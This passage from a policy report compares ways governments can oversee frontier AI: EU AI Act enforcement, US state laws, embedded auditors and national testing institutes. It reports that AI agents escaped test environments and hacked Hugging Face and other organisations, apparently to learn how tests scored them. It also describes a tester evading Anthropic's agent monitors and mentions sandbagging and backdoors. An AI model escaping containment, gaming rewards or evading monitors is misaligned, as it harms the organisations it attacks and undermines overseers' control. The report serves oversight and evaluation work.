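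Companies can show compliance by following a Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among those that have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. They also promise to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, describes outside expert testing of very capable models as a duty, so the European rules already go beyond self-assessment.

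The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Enforcement can then go through four steps:

1. Under Article 91, the Office asks the provider for documents and information. It must give the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline, and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
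2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the answers aren't enough. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the detailed rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on how providers must grant access and how the Commission appoints independent experts.
3. Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to act, which may mean restricting the model on the EU market, withdrawing it or recalling it.
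4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A 3 percent fine for OpenAI would have been a little under €400 million on its 2025 figures, according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*. The Office can fine a company without proving that its model is dangerous. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". She added that the Office can also reach companies based in the United States.

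A scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt the Office to act. If a simple majority of its members votes for an alert about a model, the Office can respond with a request, an evaluation or a demand for measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

### The first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Office soon had a case when OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, Anthropic's testing partner Irregular had misconfigured the tests, so Claude had real internet access when it should have been working in a simulation. Government testers have had similar trouble. Schwab and colleagues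 report that AISI recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten of its evaluation runs.

Both companies briefed the Commission before its powers took effect, according to The Financial Express. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set of requests, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

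In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission's inquiries into the hacks as a test of the Act. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cited the Euronews report as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. Constantin had not verified the report.

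Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the Office therefore sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. According to Soares, it has also admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when the company's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

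Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This weakens the main argument for relying on them, because a developer can know more about its model than anyone else and still not know enough to file a complete report. Fining a company for failing to report incidents does little about those it hasn't noticed, though it may push the company to monitor its agents more closely.

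Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on ideas such as placing a model on the market. Those ideas are hard to apply to a model that has never been released, even if it has broken into a real company's computers. The Act also exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that this exemption puts testing outside the Office's authority.

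According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that the duties begin with the first large training run. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That fits Article 55, which covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it.

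The dispute matters for this option because developers' biggest advantage over other testers is that they can study a model before release. If the narrow reading of the Act prevails, the law will be weakest during that period, and the public will depend on what companies choose to report.

The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Nobody has yet been fined, so it isn't clear whether European courts would accept the Commission's reading.

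### California and South Korea

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) relies more heavily on the developer. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including when they use a model only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum European fine for OpenAI would be several hundred times larger. Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to commit to little in them.

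The two laws define harm differently. SB 53's categories of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterpart in the EU rules. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the two laws that also found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. If several agents probed several companies' systems without doing much damage to any of them, the incidents could go unreported for either reason.

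It is less clear whom South Korea's Framework Act covers. Schwab and colleagues count its evaluation duty as one of two binding ones on model developers, but they also write that no jurisdiction outside the EU binds a model developer in this way. The Korean duty may apply to companies as suppliers of AI products and not specifically as developers of general-purpose models. Until that is clear, other governments shouldn't expect the Act to produce a second set of evaluations comparable to Europe's.

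### Whether the threat of punishment is enough

A developer's stake in the release gives it a reason to test lightly and give itself the benefit of the doubt. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. In other risky industries, independent risk officers and internal auditors help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks lack these safeguards, among other things.

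Supporters reply that a company also has a lot to lose from a false report. The European fines are large enough to matter, and the risk of losing access to the European market should matter more. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessments, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic did publish accounts of their agents hacking other organisations, even though the accounts were embarrassing and invited investigation.

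Those disclosures count in the companies' favour, but the missing RubyGems report counts against OpenAI, and outsiders can't know how many incidents went undisclosed. Concern for reputation probably encourages disclosure most when a victim is likely to notice and complain, and less when only the company has seen a disappointing test result.

The threat of a fine is also limited in practice. Proceedings usually take months or years, and Brussels isn't currently discussing a ban on any model, according to ZDFheute. An EU official told the news agency AFP that the bloc's dependence on the United States influences enforcement. President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement of the Act, which suggests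 that the groups don't take it for granted.

Claims for damages would put pressure on developers without depending on the Commission, but the law on them is unsettled. Gori points out that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. If courts accepted that argument for an escaped agent, the developer might avoid paying for the harm without showing that it had contained the agent properly. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warns that it isn't always clear whether the developer or the user of an agent is liable for a hack. Members of the European Parliament from four political groups have asked the Commission for a law on AI liability.

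### What a country without such a law gets

Most countries impose no such duties on developers, so at best they can hope to benefit from the duties other countries impose. This has happened with privacy, where many companies rebuilt their data systems to meet European rules and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else.

Schwab and colleagues set out two opposing arguments about whether AI companies will apply European rules worldwide. Christoph (2026) argues that they mostly won't, because a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full documentation and everyone else the legal minimum. This is cheap compared with building the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where European rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) argues that signatories of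 the Code of Practice will follow it everywhere, because its safety measures already apply to the model rather than the products built on it, and making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

Iradukunda's argument is convincing for changes made in training, which every user gets, but less so for safeguards added afterwards. Anthropic already offers one model with two levels of safeguards, so a company could in principle also vary them by country. Neither argument has much bearing on documents. Anyone with an internet connection, including a ministry in Nairobi, can read a framework published under SB 53. But the rules on the AI Office's proceedings protect confidential information in the answers it receives.

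Incident reports may be the least useful to countries outside the EU. The Commission asked which incidents occurred in Europe, and its official tied the Act to effects on the EU market. Some of the escaped agents attacked Australian websites, according to Punto Informatico. On the official's reading, an attack that affected only Australia might fall outside the Act, even if the same model were on sale in the EU. Similarly, a recall under Article 93 would remove a model only from the European market, unless the developer chose to withdraw it everywhere.

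A smaller country could ask for more at little cost to the developer. It could require any company that sells a frontier model there to hand over, in confidence, the documents it has already given to Brussels, and to report incidents that affect the country's own people and firms. Christoph's point about cheap paperwork applies, since an extra copy of an existing report costs almost nothing. But with its small market, the country would have as little leverage over developers as it has when it asks for an institute's findings, and it would still need someone who could read the documents and notice what was missing.

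## The case for independent auditors

Supporters of AI auditing want an arrangement for frontier models similar to the one for company accounts. An investor in Lagos can buy shares in an American company without inspecting its books, because an accounting firm has already examined them, including unpublished records, and signed an opinion that anyone can read. Similarly, one auditor with deep access to an AI developer could inform every government that reads its report, and none of those governments would need its own laboratory.

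Independent auditing is meant to combine a developer's knowledge of its model with an institute's lack of a stake in the release. An auditor could spend longer at the company than an institute usually can, compare the company's confidential records with its public claims, and publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets in them. It could also check things that tests of a finished model can't show, such as whether staff follow the company's safety rules when a release is running late.

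The value of an independent audit depends largely on whether the auditor can report bad news and still be hired the next year. Financial auditors have had trouble with this. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the United States set up a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies, but AI auditors have no such board yet.

### What an audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, proposes that auditors check a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended harmful behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

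The main reason to audit the whole company is that a finding can be correct about one system but misleading about the rest. An auditor may find the public chatbot well guarded while staff use a stronger version with fewer restrictions. The company may loosen a filter a week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still do the task when other software splits it into many small steps. And if thieves copy the model's parameters from a poorly protected server, they can run it without any of the safeguards the auditor assessed.

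The design therefore ties each conclusion to a model version, its safety settings and the way it reaches users. When any of these changes significantly, the conclusion lapses until someone reviews it. A ministry could then look up whether the audit still covered the model in its hospitals, which it can't do with a system card.

Audits would also come in four levels, so that readers know how much to trust them.

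| Level of assurance | Time and access | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; testers query several versions of the model and see a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
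| Moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, plus company records and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, rules that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
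| Very high | Continuous; checks built into the hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends limited assurance as the minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as an early goal for the leading companies. As of January 2026, nobody could carry out the two higher levels, and the paper's optimistic dates for them were early and late 2027. The cost figures are rough estimates.

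Even at the moderate level, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Such an audit would be very useful to a government that trusts a developer to be honest but not to be careful. If the government doubts the developer's honesty, it would have to wait for audits at the higher levels.

The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. They know the work better than almost anyone, but their organisations would gain from a bigger market for audits.

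### How much a tester needs to see

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They also describe three levels of access.

At the lowest level, called black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers. A generous developer also lets them see the model's written reasoning and try versions with the safeguards off. This can uncover obvious dangers, but nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on the tester's skill. Black-box testing has also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Charnock and colleagues think it supports only basic assurance, which may be enough for a minor update.

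Grey-box access also lets testers see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word and train the model further on their own data. Suppose a model would answer a question about nerve agents correctly once in a thousand attempts. A black-box tester who asks a hundred times will probably never see the right answer, while a tester who can see the probabilities may notice that the model can produce it. Further training can make the model refuse less, so the tester can also find knowledge that refusals would hide. These tests make a finding that the model lacks a dangerous ability much more convincing.

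White-box access lets testers read and alter a model's internal workings. This gives the most accurate results and the best chance of catching a model that deliberately underperforms. But most of the evidence for this comes from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

The authors believe these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, but concede that others could read the Code differently. They consider grey-box access clearly feasible now, because a developer can offer it through an online interface while keeping the model's parameters on its own servers.

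Time is often the scarcest of the three. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models released in 2025, had about a week. With three weeks or less, testers can usually run their existing tests but can't design new ones, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. When a report says outside testers found no evidence of a dangerous ability, a ministry should first check how long they had.

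Testers often lack information too. METR had to rely on OpenAI's word that METR's findings on one model did not contradict the company's internal results. That assurance is better than nothing, but it means that what looks like an outside check still depends partly on the developer's self-assessment.

### Working inside the company

Auditors given more time with a finished model would still miss what happened in the months before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

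*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how independent auditing could work. Outside evaluators would usually be based in the developer's offices and have the same access as its own risk assessors or senior safety researchers. They could test the systems that monitor AI agents, read agent logs and incident reports, interview engineers and follow internal messages. The developer could refuse a request only if it gave them a specific reason.

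They would start with the company's internal use of AI and ask three things:

- Do the monitors notice when an agent does something harmful?
- Can agents get around the limits on what they may reach?
- Do models keep to their developers' intentions throughout training?

The last of these is hard to judge from a finished model, because signs of trouble can appear during training and then no longer be visible. During one stage of training, for example, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent.

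The evaluators would report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, who would be accountable for the company's response. If that response was too weak, the evaluators could go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They would also publish a detailed report at least every three months, and the company would say publicly which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected others. The evaluators would go to a government only if the company's own bodies had failed to deal with a very serious concern. Charnock and colleagues leave government reporting for later, because companies that take part voluntarily might back out if evaluators could report them to the authorities.

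The paper compares embedded evaluators with the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants and the examiners who work permanently inside the largest American banks. These inspectors and examiners work for regulators with legal powers over the plant or bank. An embedded evaluator is there by invitation, so the host can narrow or end the work much more easily.

### METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI

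In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from somewhere else, so the monitors ignored it. METR said this flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The tester also found that nobody was monitoring the helper agents that other agents passed work to, and Anthropic fixed this within a day. For a trial this small, the findings are good evidence that outsiders can find things that a company's own staff have missed.

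The attack on Hugging Face in July was a harder case. OpenAI let staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices. They had planned to stay for two days but worked there for six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to address gaps in early drafts of their report. They studied records of what the agents had done and asked how OpenAI had assembled those records. When the first set proved too limited, they requested a fuller one.

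According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. They also had far too much material for a few people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Under the agreement, OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from the report.

Despite this, the August report gave outsiders an independent account of why the agents acted as they did. A main motive was to find out how the test was scoring them. Charnock and colleagues connect this with o3, which became more intent on earning rewards as training went on. If they are right, sealing the test environment better would not remove the underlying cause, and agents trained in similar ways may behave like this elsewhere. Other governments would want to know that, and they could hardly have learned it from testing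 the released model. The investigators also published the limits on their access and explained how much the redactions mattered, so readers can judge how far to trust the conclusions.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September both companies promised to make this kind of access routine. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would host evaluators on an ongoing basis, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access". Later that month several leading developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would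 report to.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have quite different jobs:

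- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. They will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It also expects to test the company's monitors.
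- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says it will also publish what it learns.

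Several researchers said this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even those two can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

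In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, praised OpenAI's choice of assessors and its willingness to admit them without being forced to, but found that the programme did not meet the September pledge. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and, he noted, did not mention Altman's stronger promise. His reading seems fair, because a team that spends four months on agreed questions can still find a lot, as METR did in much shorter visits, but it doesn't have an employee's access.

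Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check compliance with the part of the law that requires developers to publish a safety framework. An auditor could therefore approve a company that complied fully but had promised very little, which is a real possibility given how vague most frameworks were in 2025. The law also lets developers choose their own auditors.

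### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

An auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests several protections, most of them from financial auditing. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company. People should wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Fees must never depend on the result, and an audit firm shouldn't get too much of its income from one client. In other industries, the warning level is often 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. With so few frontier developers, a specialist auditor might not be able to stay below that.

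The paper acknowledges that these rules leave a gap. An auditor chosen by the company it audits knows that the company can choose a different one next time. The paper calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture shows how hard it is to find an independent auditor. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic itself lists financial independence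 among the things it looks for in an evaluator. Accenture may do careful work, but a ministry abroad has no way to tell, so it should give more weight to METR's report on Anthropic.

Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money. This would remove the fee, but a non-profit still needs the company to give it access again. If its staff, reputation and donors all depend on access to frontier models, it could soften a report for fear of losing that access, much as it could if it were paid a fee.

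Auditors' right to publish has improved, though unevenly. METR didn't need the companies' approval for its May report on risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Under its new agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues want every developer to accept similar limits and reject arrangements that would let a company block a report altogether.

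Stricter terms apply to conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Staff often know things the documents leave out, so this rule gives OpenAI some control over that information.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, evaluators who rely on frank interviews would be worse off if staff believe the dismissed employees' account.

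*Frontier AI Auditing* adopts another accounting rule, that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion and say so. A government abroad could apply this rule itself, for example by counting a missing or heavily redacted audit against a supplier.

### What this would change for other countries

Governments outside the United States would still depend on others, though in somewhat different ways. METR is in Berkeley and subject to American law. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information, which could keep a Kenyan or Brazilian expert off an audit team. If the White House could ask companies to hold models back from AISI, it could presumably ask them to hold models back from a foreign auditor too. Apollo's team shows that a group with a London base can work inside an American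 developer, but OpenAI decides whether the team stays after four months.

Foreign governments would also see less than the audited company does. Under the January design, auditors give their full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while everyone else gets a redacted version or a summary. Regulators in other countries might not be among those who receive the full report. Even a redacted version or summary would give most governments more than they get today, because the auditor would have seen the evidence behind it.

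The first embedded assessments may not answer the questions ministries in other countries care about most. OpenAI's four assessments focus on whether models behave as intended during training and internal use. Every country has an interest in that, since an escaped agent can attack computers anywhere. But a health ministry that wants to know whether a model gives safe advice to patients in Portuguese will learn little from them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to confirm or disprove. This makes a report easier to use, but only for claims the developer has made.

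A foreign government would have more say if it were the auditor's client, as the EU's AI Office is under its contract with METR. The contract gives the Office skills it lacks, but it also means METR advises the regulator while working inside companies the Office regulates. This conflict of interest will be hard to avoid while so few organisations can do the work.

Smaller countries could share the cost of an independent auditor. On the January estimates, auditing five developers twice a year at the moderate level would cost about $10 million. Split among twenty governments, that is $500,000 each, a small fraction of a typical safety institute's budget. The auditor would not need fees from developers, and the governments could request tests in their own languages and receive the full reports in confidence. Developers would still have to give the auditor access, which the AI Office can legally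 require but most other governments could only request.

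## The case for testing at home

A government that commissions an audit still needs people who can tell whether it was thorough, and supporters of national testing argue that officials learn this best by running tests themselves. For example, a ministry might receive two reports on the same model, one from a team that got it to break into a practice network and one from a team that failed. The teams may have spent different amounts on computing. In July 2026 AISI warned that people who rely on cheaper tests risk underestimating models' hacking abilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An experienced tester would ask about the budget, while an official without that experience might not know to ask.

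A country with its own testers can also ask questions that foreign institutes have little reason to ask. In February 2026 a gunwoman killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned her from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute for technical advice. By April, he said, the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" (CityNews, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). An institute in London or Washington would have had little reason to investigate when an American company should call the Canadian police.

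A country with its own testers also has more to offer other governments. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to hold regular exchanges on frontier models' abilities and on evaluation methods, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* adds that they will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This comes closer to sharing unpublished findings than anything the Network has announced. Canada's place in the alliance probably mattered at least as much as its testing skill, but a country with neither would have had little to offer.

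### What a testing programme needs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the obvious model for a national programme, though an expensive one. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, while CSIS counted 20 to 30 staff at other established institutes in 2024. AISI's leaders include a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in 2025, describes how staff test a new model. They start with automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks in all, including checking and writing up the results. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two looking for better ways to draw out the model's abilities and get past its safeguards. They do the most thorough work only after a large jump in ability, with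 outside experts attacking the model and perhaps a human uplift study, which can take several more weeks. The institute called this sequence an ideal that it was still working towards. Outside evaluators of two Claude models had a week's access in 2025, which would barely be enough time for the automated tests.

Testing needs secure premises for handling secret information about weapons and the groups that want them, and private test sets that developers can't train their models on. Testers must keep the tasks they use to improve a model's performance separate from those they use to score it, or they will overestimate its ability. They also need results from people on the same tasks, since a score of 60 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how a competent biologist would do.

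Talita Dias of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, collected figures on the cost of testing in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (February 2026). By Dias's estimate, testing a medium to large model takes at least four to eight GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and a very large model can take dozens of the most advanced ones. Renting GPUs from Google costs between about $500 and $64,000 a month, depending on their power. A year at the top rate would cost $768,000.

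Her figures for public funding put that in perspective.

| Programme | Allocation in US dollars | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 82 million | Safety institute |
| United Kingdom | 65 million | Safety institute |
| European Union | 51 million | AI Office, which Dias counts as a safety institute |
| Canada | 36.5 million | Safety institute, apparently over five years |
| Brazil | about 7 million | Trust and safety in general |
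| India | about 2 million | Trust and safety in general |

Dias lists the four largest sums as allocations for 2025, but the Canadian one looks like a mistake. Canada launched its institute with 50 million Canadian dollars (roughly $36.5 million) over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. That is a little over $7 million a year, close to the $10 million that CSIS gave as typical. The other sums may also mix annual and longer-term funding, so the table is a better guide to the gap between rich and poor countries than to any one budget. A year of Google's most powerful GPUs would cost more than a third of India's allocation, not including staff.

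Broad question-and-answer testing is cheaper. Researchers at Stanford ran 30 models through 42 scenarios for the HELM project, spending about $38,000 on access to the closed models and about 19,500 GPU-hours on the open ones. A small institute with eight GPUs would need over three months to repeat the open part, but it would rarely want to test so many models at once. Hacking tests are harder to do cheaply. AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", so a small institute that saves money on them may wrongly reassure its government.

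### Where national programmes stand

Canada's AI safety institute, which shares the initials CAISI with the American one, had not changed its name by December 2026. A national strategy published in June promised to expand the institute's ability "to conduct transparent evaluations of AI models" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) and included C$50 million for it (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). In December, AI minister Evan Solomon added C$2 million for research on defence against cyberattacks, days after an apparent attack on federal systems affected at least 4,600 people and organisations (Global News, 2026, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*).

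None of these announcements mentions a Canadian test of an unreleased model. The review of OpenAI covered a product that Canadians were already using. Another Government of Canada *Question Period Note* describes the institute as still setting up partnerships with AI companies.

Australia's AI safety institute has been recruiting in Silicon Valley. The country's signals intelligence agency says its access to models depends on its relationship with the United States and that it learns of AI incidents largely from the media, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). In November, after an AI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, the government proposed a safety regulator that would work with the institute. Developers would have to allow independent evaluation, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes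 AI safety regulator*. That article doesn't mention any duty to submit models before release, and neither article reports that Australia has tested a model.

South Korea's institute signed an agreement with Canada's in July 2026 to exchange information on risks, tools and evaluations. The Korean institute's director, Myuhng-Joo Kim, calls the institute "a sherpa" and not a regulator, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). The agreement covers testing from development to deployment, so it allows tests before release, but it doesn't show that Korea has done any.

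Singapore has done a lot of work on tools and on testing products in use. In 2025 it ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Japan and Kenya have taken part in the Network's joint tests. Dias counts India among the countries that already have a safety institute, while the opinion article in Hindustan Times urged it to get one.

None of these four countries tested Claude Mythos when Anthropic first withheld it, if CEPA is right that no one outside the United States except AISI had access. It is unclear whether any of them has tested another model before release. In the best-documented cases, the testers were British or American.

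The European Union has committed to funding an evaluation capacity by 2027. It will then have both skilled testers and the legal right to demand access, a combination no other jurisdiction in this group has. Until then, the AI Office depends on contractors such as METR. Its known enforcement so far consists of requests for information, not model tests.

### Testing open-weight models

An institute that no developer will deal with can still test open-weight models on its own computers, as CAISI did with DeepSeek. Inspect, AISI's free software, handles most of the routine work. It sends each question to the model and manages longer conversations and any tools the model uses. It can also pass the answers to a second model, which grades them against criteria written by experts. Staff check some of those grades against the experts' own. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh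 and Camilleri, 2026) reports that institutes in several countries, including the United States, already use Inspect.

The remaining work is mostly writing good tests, which local people can often do better than foreign specialists. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian group, had Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and members of affected communities write about 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes. Another Indian team adapted a well-known bias test, which had left out caste. Before running it, they had to check every question template, translate the test into seven languages, have people verify the translations and devise new scoring methods.

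Open models tend to match the abilities of closed models a few months later, so testing them also gives some indication of what closed models can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the gap at about four months. AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for two Chinese models on hacking tasks.

Suppose a developer releases a closed model at the start of January. On these figures, an open model with similar hacking skills would appear between May and the start of August. An institute would need up to two weeks to run automated tests on it, or perhaps two months for the full sequence that AISI describes. Sometime between mid-May and the end of September, the institute would therefore know roughly what the closed model could do, but by then the developer may well have released a better one.

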